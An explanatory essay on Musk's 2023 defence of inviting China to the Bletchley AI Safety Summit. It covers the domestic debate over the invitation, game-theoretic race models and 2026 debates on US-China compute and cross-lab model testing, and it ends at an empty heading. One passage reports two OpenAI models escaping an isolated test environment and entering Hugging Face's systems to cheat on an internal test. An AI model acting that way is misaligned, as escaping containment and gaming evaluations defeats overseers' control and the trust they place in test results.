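# Elon Musk's defence of inviting China to the 2023 AI Safety Summit

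## What did Musk say about China, and in what setting?

On the evening of 2 November 2023, Elon Musk told the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that China's presence at the first AI Safety Summit had been "essential". "If they are not participants," Musk added, "it's pointless." Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, owned the social network X (formerly Twitter), and had launched an AI company, xAI, that July. Sunak was interviewing him before an invited audience at Lancaster House in London, shortly after closing the summit. Sunak had invited China despite objections from within his own Conservative Party.

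### The summit and the Bletchley Declaration

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It aimed to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). About 150 people came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They included the American vice president, Kamala Harris, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, according to RTÉ's *Elon Musk says good for UK, US and China to align* (2023). China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology.

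China's presence was new for talks of this kind. The think-tank analyst Michael Frank pointed out in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that China was not in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, where governments already discussed AI. Eight other countries at Bletchley, including Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, were also in none of the three.

On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of advanced AI. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) recognises that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentional or not, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The countries and the EU agreed to build a shared scientific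 understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, while accepting that those policies might differ.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed a plan for governments to help test the next generation of models before release. The participants named in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) include Musk's xAI but not China, which had endorsed only the more general statement. RTÉ reported that Britain had not invited China to the more sensitive sessions that day. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China's science ministry later said Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the Thursday, although Britain had left China off its list of "like-minded" participants and Wu was missing from the group photograph. Both accounts can be true if Wu attended the ministers' meeting but not the session on testing.

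Prime Minister Rishi Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Musk. British officials had offered Musk the conversation because they were so pleased that he had come, as Stacey (2023) reported for the Guardian in *'Fireside chat' Musk on charm setting as Sunak becomes talkshow host*. Sunak was also courting investors. When Musk said that founders who take high risks need high rewards, Sunak replied that Britain's tax system supported that. Musk was more ambivalent about the summit than he appeared on stage. Hours earlier he had posted a cartoon mocking political leaders who professed to take AI risk seriously there, as Henshall (2023) reported for Time in *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*. That evening he thanked Sunak for holding the summit and predicted that it would "go down in history as being very important".

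The audience consisted mainly of business leaders. Organisers seated journalists in the back rows and took no questions from them, according to the eyewitness account in the New Statesman's *Sunak's softball interview with Elon Musk was embarrassing to watch* (2023). The talk was not broadcast live. It went out later on X, Musk's platform, as The London Economic noted.

### The exchange on China

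Musk brought up China himself during the Lancaster House conversation. Just after naming the San Francisco Bay Area and London as the two leading centres of AI development, he said it would be good if the United States, Britain and China were "aligned on safety", because "that's really where the leadership is generally". The fullest edited text of this part of the conversation is the transcript Skeptic magazine published in June 2024.

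After China came up, Sunak told Musk that inviting it had been "not an easy decision" and that a lot of people had criticised him for it, but that he thought a serious conversation required it. "It's essential," Musk said. Sunak then asked, "Should we be engaging with China? Can we trust them?"

Musk replied that without China's participation in AI safety, "it's somewhat of a moot situation". He said the objection he heard most often to regulating AI was that China would not go along with it and would "just jump into the lead and exceed us all". This is the race argument, that a country which restrains its AI developers only hands the lead to a rival that does not. Musk disputed only the premise that China would not cooperate, saying that "actually, China is willing to participate in AI safety". He thanked Sunak for the invitation, suggested that "we should thank China for attending", and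 said that he had discussed AI safety with China's leaders earlier that year and that they had taken it seriously. He then called China's participation "essential" for the second time and said that going ahead without it would be "pointless".

Musk answered Sunak's first question, whether safety efforts can succeed without China, but not his second, whether China would keep a promise about AI. He offered evidence that the Chinese government was willing to talk, which is relevant to whether it can be trusted but falls well short of settling the question. Sunak did not press him, saying instead that the Chinese delegation had engaged in the discussions and signed the same communiqué as everyone else. He called that "a good start" and moved on to open-source models. The journalists in the room had no chance to question Musk about it either.

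It is also not quite clear what Musk thought would be pointless. Coming straight after "having them here", the word could refer only to the summit, since a global meeting on AI safety fails at its task if it leaves out one of the leading AI powers. Read with "moot" a few sentences earlier, it refers to AI safety rules in general, which is a much larger claim. Minutes before, Musk had told Sunak that even without firm regulations or enforcement powers, a government that had insight into AI and could raise concerns with the public would be "very powerful". Britain could do that whether or not China took part, so the remark does not fit easily with the larger claim.

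### How reliable is the wording?

Skeptic's editors describe their changes as minor, but they altered some words. In their version, Musk tells Sunak that he has been "somewhat concerned" about AI for a long time, while Henshall quoted him as saying "somewhat of a Cassandra". The China passage is therefore worth checking against other records.

*Elon Musk and Rishi Sunak chat China, killer robots* (Smout, 2023), the Reuters report, has almost the same words as Skeptic. The minor difference is that Reuters puts "really" at the end of the sentence about China being essential, while Skeptic puts it at the start of the next one. In a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*, Seal (2023) wrote that Musk called the decision to invite China "very good". Those words are missing from the China passage in Skeptic and in a machine transcript of nearly the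 whole recording on the podcast app Metacast. The transcript is listed as Metacast's *Latest* (2026) because the uploader described the recording as Musk's latest interview, two and a half years after it took place. In it, Musk does say "very good" a little earlier, about governments being able to raise concerns with the public. Perhaps he also murmured it while Sunak was talking about China and the software missed it, or perhaps the Bloomberg report misplaced the phrase. "Essential" is safer to quote because both Skeptic and Reuters have it.

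The machine transcript is full of errors, such as "magic gene" where Musk said "genie", but it includes some things that Skeptic's editors cut, including the order of events. The word "essential" appears in the middle of Sunak's sentence about serious conversations, so Musk probably said it over him, before Sunak had asked for an opinion. Sunak also prefaced his questions with "You do business all around the world", and ended by asking whether the invitation had been the right thing to do. Trust was one of three questions in a row, which makes it easier to see how Musk could pass over it.

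Another cut affects Musk's account of his talks in China. In the machine transcript, he recalls telling the leadership that AI safety "is really something that they should care about". IoT World Today's *Elon Musk Calls AI Force for Good at AI Safety Summit*, reported from the X stream, includes the same clause. Musk was saying that he had made an appeal to the leadership and that they had received it well.

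Musk spoke at Lancaster House in London, not at Bletchley Park, which he had visited the day before. Retellings often get this wrong. The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) has him addressing the summit in its headline, though the article correctly places him at Lancaster House, and an RTÉ photo caption has Musk and Sunak talking "at today's summit". The confusion is understandable because it was unclear whether the event was part of the summit. Smout called it the summit's final event, while Frank called it "ostensibly a distinct event".

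Musk was approving a decision that Sunak had already taken and carried out, though some retellings give the impression that Musk helped to bring China in. By the time Musk spoke, Sunak had publicly defended the invitation in his address of 26 October (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*), Wu had come to Bletchley, and China had endorsed the declaration.

### Musk's visit to China and his interests there

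The trip Musk referred to lasted 44 hours, from 30 May to 1 June 2023. He posted almost nothing about it, so MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk’s quiet, untweeted China trip* (2023) reconstructed it from Chinese government readouts and sightings on social media. He met Qin Gang, then foreign minister, on the day he landed. The next day he met Jin Zhuanglong, the minister for industry and information technology, and visited the commerce ministry. He also met Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who was not previously known to have met a foreign chief executive one-on-one, according to a Reuters report cited by Fortune (2023). He dined with the head of the battery maker CATL and ended the trip at Tesla's factory in Shanghai.

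These people were senior enough for "the leadership in China" to be a fair description. It is harder to establish what they said about AI, because the accounts of it come from Musk. In *Qin Gang Meets with Chief Executive Officer of Tesla Elon Musk* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Qin talks about China's modernisation, its opening to foreign business and the prospects for electric vehicles, and Musk says he opposes decoupling the American and Chinese supply chains. These are topics one would expect a foreign minister and a car maker to discuss, and Musk could still have had a longer conversation about AI with Ding or Jin. But his statement that AI safety was "my main subject of discussion" rests on his word.

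Musk had consistently said that China was interested in regulating AI. IndustryWeek's *Musk Says China Detailed Plans to Regulate AI* reports that in his first public comments on the trip, the following Monday, he described "very productive discussions" on AI risks and the need for oversight, and said that officials had told him of plans to regulate AI. He also said he had warned them that an overwhelmingly powerful digital superintelligence built in China would threaten the Chinese government's sovereignty. This argument was shrewd because it appealed to the government's interest in staying in control and did not depend on goodwill towards the West. In July he told two American congressmen that China was "definitely interested" in an international framework for AI regulation, according to Singh and Tong of Reuters.

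At that July event Musk also called himself "kind of pro-China", a remark reported by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023). He had commercial reasons to be. Tesla built and sold cars in China under the oversight of the officials he had just met, and publicly thanking their government could only help. He also had an interest in xAI, which he launched on the same day as the talk with the congressmen. As the owner of an AI developer, he stood to lose from rules that bound only American companies and to gain from rules that also bound their Chinese competitors. Neither interest shows that he was insincere, and he had been warning about AI for nearly a decade, since well before xAI existed. But he did have a stake in the answer, and Sunak's remark about doing business all around the world was the closest anyone on stage came to mentioning it.

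### How others used the quotation

In Britain, much of the criticism was about the interview rather than what Musk said about China. Ed Vaizey, a Conservative peer and former culture minister, called Musk's inclusion a "pathetic gimmick". Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, wrote in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak seemed to have withstood the controversy over China's attendance, and quoted Musk's "essential" in the same sentence. But he also listed seeking Musk's "approval for the decision to invite China" among the things that might seem to devalue the office of prime minister. Both points seem right. Musk's endorsement was useful to Sunak against his critics, but the prime minister had publicly sought it from a man whose company was a party to that day's testing agreement.

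On 6 November, within four days of Musk's remark, the state-owned newspaper China Daily opened a short editorial, *China's AI initiative serves common good* (2023), with Musk thanking Sunak and saying "If they're not participants, it's pointless." The editorial also cited a similar comment from Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and reported that Chinese institutions had filed 29,863 AI-related patent applications in the previous year, more than 40 percent of the world total. It concluded that nobody with a basic knowledge of AI could sensibly "keep China away from any global AI summit", and criticised "scatterbrained Western politicians" for having tried to do so before Bletchley.

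China Daily's editorial quoted Musk accurately but used his words for a different purpose. Musk had presented China's participation as a condition for AI safety to work. That places a demand on China as much as on its hosts, because China has to attend and then take part in the safety measures. China Daily left out this demand and kept only the claim to a seat at every future summit.

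## Why did critics oppose the invitation, and how were they answered?

### From "like-minded countries" to an invitation

When Sunak promoted the summit in Washington in June 2023, Downing Street said only that Britain would invite "like-minded" countries, which seemed to rule China out. Some of the first to object were Conservatives who wanted China there. In *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*, Devlin (2023) quoted Tobias Ellwood, chair of the Commons defence committee, as saying that China should "absolutely" come because borders would not contain the threat. Alicia Kearns, chair of the foreign affairs committee, wanted Britain to understand China's AI capabilities better and to seek global standards.

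In July Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, also argued against excluding China. "It's never sensible to exclude the people who are leading in certain areas," he told a Tony Blair Institute conference (The National, 2023). In August the Labour MP Darren Jones proposed a club of the most advanced AI nations that would include China. He doubted that the United States would accept a regulator with powers over American companies, "especially when they fear that China will just do what it wants anyway" (UKTN, 2023).

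In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, researchers convened by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, gave two reasons for inviting China to the first summit rather than a later one. They argued that China was more likely to adopt a global framework if it could see itself as one of the creators, and that Chinese AI policy might soon become harder to influence. They also noted that not all of them favoured an invitation.

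In September 2023 the public learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher that March, under the Official Secrets Act, on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The news strengthened calls by Conservative backbenchers for the government to formally classify China as a "threat" rather than an "epoch-defining challenge", the term Sunak preferred. The researcher insisted that he was completely innocent, The Independent reported, and prosecutors dropped the case in September 2025 before it came to trial.

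About a week after the news broke, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China. He said the government could not keep the public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", HuffPost UK reported. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Financial Times that he was still "working through" what part China would play. An MP had also asked the technology department how it had assessed the effect on national security. In its reply of 17 October, published in UK Parliament's *China* (2023), the department repeated Cleverly's argument and said the invitation was in the national interest, but did not describe any assessment.

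On the morning of 26 October, Dowden told BBC radio that China had accepted. He expected its officials to come, but added that "we'll wait to see everyone who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). In his speech at the Royal Society that day, Sunak acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded and replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" the leading AI powers. After the speech, a letter from Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, appeared on X, asking him to withdraw the invitation.

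### The objections and the replies

Truss began her letter by arguing that the Chinese state had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions" and saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", according to City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules*.

The invitation's defenders hardly disputed this. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on Beijing, feared that bad rulers would use AI to detect dissent before it happened, but he still called the invitation "broadly good news" (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, replied that the summit was about safety and that Britain would not share advances in AI "with anybody but our allies" (City A.M., *UK minister*).

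Camrose's reply works as long as the dangers under discussion also threaten the Chinese government, and some clearly do. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later identified rogue AI systems and mass-casualty misuse by non-state actors as a point where British and Chinese security interests align. But the reply does not address the moral side of Truss's objection. The Bletchley Declaration lists protecting human rights among the issues countries need to address, but China could endorse that without changing anything at home, because the text lets each country set policy according to its "national circumstances".

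Truss also thought a deal with China would be worthless. "No reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, she wrote, given its "cavalier attitude to international law". Sunak's modest answer, "at least trying", committed him to an attempt but not to any particular result. Seely accepted that China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but he did not want to shut it out before the conversation had started.

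Alex Petropoulos, in *Without China onside, Sunak’s global AI safety summit will be pointless*, compared excluding China to disinviting the Soviet Union from nuclear arms talks. The comparison is a good answer to those who see distrust as a reason not to meet, since governments negotiated over nuclear weapons because they distrusted each other. It is a weaker answer to Truss's point about compliance, because the United States and the Soviet Union could count many of each other's missiles from satellites, whereas the Bletchley Declaration contains no means of checking what anyone does.

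Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, told the Daily Mail that China was a threat and that until Britain recognised this, "engaging with them only makes us look weak". He also said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". Cleverly presented engagement as one part of a policy that also included protecting British institutions and aligning with partners.

Neither man could prove his case, because what looks weak depends on the observer. Chinese state newspapers complained before the summit that Britain might not let China take a full part in it. In September, China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023) blamed "anti-China forces" in London politics for undoing the goodwill from Cleverly's recent visit to Beijing. The Global Times quoted a Chinese security scholar who accused "like-minded" countries of following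 the United States in forming a "small circle" that excluded China.

Truss next cited a decision Dowden himself had made. In 2020, as digital secretary, he had ordered the removal of equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks. Truss wrote that worries about China's attitude to technology had been "a significant factor" in that decision, as quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023), and that it should have guided the summit's guest list. A month before her letter, Dowden had told the Financial Times that he was "totally clear about the national security implications of China", but he did not discuss Huawei.

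The comparison with Huawei is fairly weak, because Huawei's equipment would have been part of Britain's communications network for years, while a delegation at a conference learns only what other participants choose to reveal. The precedent is a better argument against sharing technical work with China, and Britain in effect followed it by keeping China out of the talks on testing models.

The last objection was that Britain should have worked with its allies first. In September, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2023) had described the choice as between inviting China and holding a more exclusive gathering for the G7 and other countries that wanted to protect liberal democracy. Truss wanted the exclusive gathering. Sunak tried to do both by including China in the general discussion and limiting the sensitive part to a smaller group of allies. This was probably the government's best reply to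 any of the objections, although it meant conceding that the critics were partly right.

There is little evidence of opposition from outside the Conservative Party. Jones, the Labour MP, wanted China included, and the doubters in the GovAI group are unnamed. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a short summary of a news article, mentions resistance from Japan, the United States and the European Union, but names no official and gives no reasons. If those governments did object, they still attended.

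### The case for inviting China

Petropoulos's article appeared in City A.M., a London business newspaper, the week before Musk called a safety effort without China "pointless", and its headline used the same word. He mainly argued that dangerous AI models are easy to copy and can do harm far from where they were built, so people everywhere are "only as safe as the least cautious developer worldwide allows us to be". For example, a model good at bioengineering could help someone create a new pathogen, and the resulting pandemic would spread beyond the country where the model was trained.

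He also explained why the West could not simply hold China back. American export controls on advanced chips worked to some extent, but China had a growing black market in the chips, and Washington had just issued new rules to close loopholes. Developers were also learning to do more with the chips they had. Petropoulos put the gain at about 2.5 times a year. Over three years that compounds to nearly 16 times, so a model that once needed 1,000 chips would need only 64. On these figures, export controls only delay China's progress, and he wanted Britain to work at the summit towards an international consensus that included China.

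According to the line beneath the article's headline, China must "agree to rules on AI" or there is barely any point in talking. The article's argument supports more limited claims, that excluding China would be a serious mistake and that export controls alone will not keep people safe.

Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda*, published on 30 October 2023, took a middle position. The London think tank accepted that the invitation "might appear contradictory". Britain had kept Huawei out of its 5G network and had joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software. Britain was also expected to stay close to the United States, which was tightening its chip controls that month.

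Even so, Chatham House favoured including China, because China was a leading developer of AI and had already written detailed rules for the technology, which would matter well beyond its borders. The government's foreign policy review left room for cooperation with China on global problems, depending on "the choices China makes". Chatham House also thought China's presence would make the summit more significant, since several G7 leaders were likely to miss it. It advised the government to be careful about the risks and to spend time persuading sceptics at home and among its allies.

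This advice was more useful than Truss's or Petropoulos's because it dealt with the terms on which China should take part. By then the government had largely settled them. Forrest and Devlin had reported on 26 October that it would invite Chinese officials only to the first day.

### What China did at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister, led the Chinese delegation. Reuters reported before the summit that it would include people from the foreign ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent.

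At the opening session on 1 November, Wu said that China was willing to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety" and to contribute to an international mechanism for governing AI. He also said that all countries, whatever their size, had "equal rights to develop and use AI", and called for countries to share AI knowledge, according to Reuters. Washington was restricting the chips that Chinese developers could buy, so these remarks seemed to be about more than safety.

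*China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, by the state news agency Xinhua, gives more detail on what the delegation wanted. The delegation promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had launched two weeks earlier, and asked for developing countries to have a larger say. It also urged governments to strengthen their control of the risks from technology. Safety was one of several items on China's agenda. The same could be said of Britain, which was using the summit to attract investment.

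Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, called China's decision to attend "massive" in an interview reported in NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023). She compared AI to climate change, where countries acting alone do not get the result they want. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration that day. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023) lists China among the countries that agreed to support an international scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, to be led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This commitment was more practical than the declaration, because each country promised to nominate experts.

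China had a smaller role on the second day. It was not part of the arrangement on testing new models, and the UK government's list of the ten companies involved includes no Chinese ones. Matt Warman, a Conservative MP and former digital minister, thought that getting China, the United States and the EU into one room was an achievement, but he told PoliticsHome that the second day's agreement was "much deeper" and all about national security.

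The evidence suggests that Britain left China out of the testing arrangement, not that China refused to join. On the summit's first day, Dowden told Bloomberg TV that some sessions were for like-minded countries and "it might not be appropriate for China to join". When a journalist asked Sunak why he had not invited China to discuss testing, he did not dispute the premise. He said it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, as Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported. China's science ministry would not explain why China had not backed the testing plan, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), and referred questions about the day's arrangements to the British. China's absence from the arrangement is therefore poor evidence that it was unwilling to have its models tested.

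Wu could attend a ministerial meeting that day without joining the testing talks because the programme kept the two separate. Donelan was to lead the meetings of ministers while Sunak convened a small group, as Forrest and Devlin had reported a week earlier.

### Were the critics wrong?

In his closing address, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that some people had argued that Britain should not invite China, and others that it could never reach an agreement with China. "Both were wrong," he said. He was right about the second group, since China had endorsed the declaration. But the first group had made a judgement about what Britain ought to do, which China's attendance could not refute.

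Truss had predicted that China would not keep its word, not that it would refuse to sign, and two days at Bletchley could not test that prediction. Signing the declaration did not show compliance, and the non-binding text gave China so little to comply with that even a government acting in bad faith would have found it hard to break. Ivana Bartoletti, chief privacy officer at the Indian technology company Wipro, welcomed the declaration but told CNBC that she hoped the next summit would bring "real teeth". China's conduct in the years since is better evidence of whether Truss was right, though still incomplete.

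The summit tested whether Britain could invite China without losing its allies' support. The American vice president and the president of the European Commission came. The United States, Japan and the EU endorsed the same declaration as China, and joined Britain's testing arrangement the next day. Several G7 leaders stayed at home, as Chatham House had expected, but there is no sign that China was the reason. The critics' fears on this point did not come true, partly because Sunak had given China a smaller role than his defence of the invitation implied.

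## Is work on AI safety pointless if China takes no part?

Musk's remarks at Lancaster House suggest an argument that AI safety rules are pointless without China. Its premises are that a country that restrains its AI developers will lose the lead to a rival that does not, that China is close enough behind the United States in AI to take the lead, and that China is willing to cooperate on safety.

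The first two premises make up the race argument, and on their own they do not favour cooperation. An American who accepts them but doubts that China will cooperate can conclude that the United States should not restrain its developers either. The race argument becomes a case for inviting China only if China is willing to cooperate, and in 2023 Musk's main evidence for that premise was his own account of his talks in Beijing.

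The conclusion could mean that no safety measure is worth taking without China, or only that some measures fail without China while others still work. Musk's premises support the stronger claim only if every safety measure slows a country down so much that it loses the lead.

### Three games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show how the two claims differ. Suppose two countries each choose either to restrain AI development or to race. The payoffs below are invented, and a higher number is better. A country's own payoff comes first and its rival's second.

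| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Self-protection game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| The country restrains, its rival races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| The country races, its rival restrains | 4, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Talks alone fail because each side gains by breaking its promise. Verification could make restraint the better choice. For example, if a country lost 2 points whenever inspectors caught it racing, they would need to catch it more than half the time. Truss's objection that China would not keep its word is strongest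 in this game.

In the stag hunt, a country that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, since restraint earns 4 and racing only 3. But a country that restrains alone earns 0. With these numbers, a country should restrain if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Talks matter most in this game, because good evidence of the other side's intentions can move both countries from racing, which earns them 1 each, to restraint, which earns them 4 each. The stag hunt also best fits what Musk told Sunak, that China was willing and that people in the West wrongly assumed it was not.

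In the self-protection game, by contrast, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. Its payoff is 3 instead of 1 if the rival also shows restraint, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. China's participation still helps, since it raises the payoff of restraint from 2 to 3, but its absence does not justify racing.

### Which facts decide between the games?

The answer depends partly on who is harmed when a developer is careless. In July 2026 OpenAI said that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did it to cheat on an internal test, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. OpenAI had good reason to prevent this regardless of what any Chinese company was doing. The more accidents hurt the developer and its country,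 the closer the situation comes to the self-protection game. An engineered pandemic is a harder case because it would spread everywhere. A careful country would still suffer from its rival's carelessness, though it would have removed one of the two possible sources.

The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that the winner of the race gains enough to outweigh the added danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the supposed danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to settle the contest. If it would not, the payoff of 4 for racing alone is far too high.

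It also matters whether a country can recover if its rival cheats. If it can see that the rival has started racing and can still catch up, it can risk trying restraint, and the threat that it will race again gives the rival a reason to hold back too. Restraint is too risky if a few months' lead is permanent.

How much a country gives up through restraint also matters. This varies so much between safety measures that no single game-theoretic model describes the choices facing the United States and China, and whether acting without China is worthwhile depends on the measure.

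### Unilateral and reciprocal measures

A unilateral measure is a safety step worth taking even if no other country takes it. Testing a model before release is the clearest example. A developer that finds its model deceiving people or helping with biological weapons can fix the problem before it endangers the developer's own customers and neighbours, and the delay can be short.

Securing a model's weights is another measure, and it would become more valuable if China refused to cooperate. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model, so protecting them matters more when a rival is racing.

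A country also gets most of the benefit of incident reporting even if others take no part, because its other developers can check their own systems for the same fault. Reporting causes the developer some embarrassment, and a report may help attackers if it comes out before the fault is fixed.

Some companies have already acted without waiting for China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a unilateral commitment to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to check the company's safety practices in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). OpenAI made the same commitment, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

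These measures only partly protect a country. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and these models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to figures in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). If an American company withholds a dangerous capability and anyone can download a Chinese model with the same capability some months later, the American company has only delayed access by those months. The delay is worth something, but it corresponds to the 2 in the self-protection game, not the 3.

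A reciprocal measure is worth taking only if rivals take it too. Examples include slowing AI development as a whole and limiting capabilities, such as by banning the training of models beyond an agreed level of ability. The race argument is strongest against these measures.

Even so, the leading country can slow down a little by itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the lead of American companies limits how far democracies can slow down, and that if they slow by more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Slowing further without falling behind would therefore require China to slow down too.

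### How close is China?

Chinese AI models trail American ones by a matter of months. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the American lead at three to six months in late November 2026 and described it as stretching to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, also wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. These figures are rough because the gap depends on which abilities one compares.

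The gap in computing capacity is much wider. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, examines Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. It uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips are probably inside. It estimates that the site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip often used to compare computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

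That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, which Musk now runs through SpaceX. Even the top of the range would be about an eighth. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger, one of China's biggest sites, to stay far behind until at least 2028.

One site can't represent a whole country, but wider figures support the same conclusion. Another Epoch AI analysis, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's plentiful electricity could help it narrow the gap. For now, China is limited mainly by its supply of chips.

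Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier, with much less hardware at home, partly by using computing power abroad. In October, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, put the foreign computing power that China rents at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. According to Parekh, the companies also use smuggled Nvidia chips and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He reports that Washington and the American AI companies moved to block all three routes in November, so the forecast for 2027 may already be too high.

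Musk's second premise is therefore only partly right. China is close enough to the United States to follow it, but leading is harder. A company that learns from American models cannot overtake them by copying, and it would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. A pause of a few weeks would be very unlikely to give China the lead, but one of two years might well do so, particularly if Chinese companies kept their access to rented chips.

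### Musk's proposals in 2026

Musk returned to the subject in an interview with The Economist, published on 23 July 2026. He wanted the leading AI companies to hold a call about safety every few weeks and to give each other a week or two of early access to new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Musk thought governments should step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem that others had flagged. Musk wanted the arrangement to start immediately.

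Musk wanted Chinese developers to take part too, with companies reporting risks to both Washington and Beijing, according to a Chinese account of the interview, IT之家's *马斯克呼吁AI实验室携手审查安全问题* (2026). He also opposed stopping American companies from using Chinese models, because he thought this would hardly slow China. He expected China to solve its chip shortage by developing its own lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. He may be right in the long run, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that the shortage will last for years.

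In September he gave more detail by video at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺* (2026) gives the fullest account, in Chinese. Every AI company has its own tests, for example of whether a model will help make biological weapons or deliberately deceive people. Musk proposed that each developer let its competitors run their tests on a new model before release. If the developer ignored a problem, the competitors could publicly call the release unsafe, and he expected fear of legal liability to make the developer act. He said the scheme had to include China to be really effective. International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and leading Chinese developers among the companies he wanted to involve.

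This argument is better and more modest than the one he made in 2023. American companies could start testing each other's models now, without China. OpenAI and Anthropic had already done something similar in August 2025, when they published the results of tests on each other's models, although those models were public by then. If the scheme is worth starting at once but would work better with China in it, then Musk is defending the weak claim, whatever he meant by "pointless" at Lancaster House.

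Including China would be difficult, though. Competitors would test a model by sending it questions and collecting its answers, and a company can use those answers for distillation, which means training its own model to imitate the one that produced them. American developers would be giving Chinese rivals early access to the material they are trying to withhold. Developers could limit the number of questions, but that would make the tests less thorough. Competitors of any nationality would also have a motive to raise false alarms, and Musk's own company would get an early look at everyone else's models.

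Musk's rivals Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to admit independent evaluators rather than competitors. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did support more cooperation across the industry and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies chips to many AI developers, told the same conference that safety was first of all an engineering problem and that the point was to build AI safely, not simply to slow the industry down.

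### Amodei's plan

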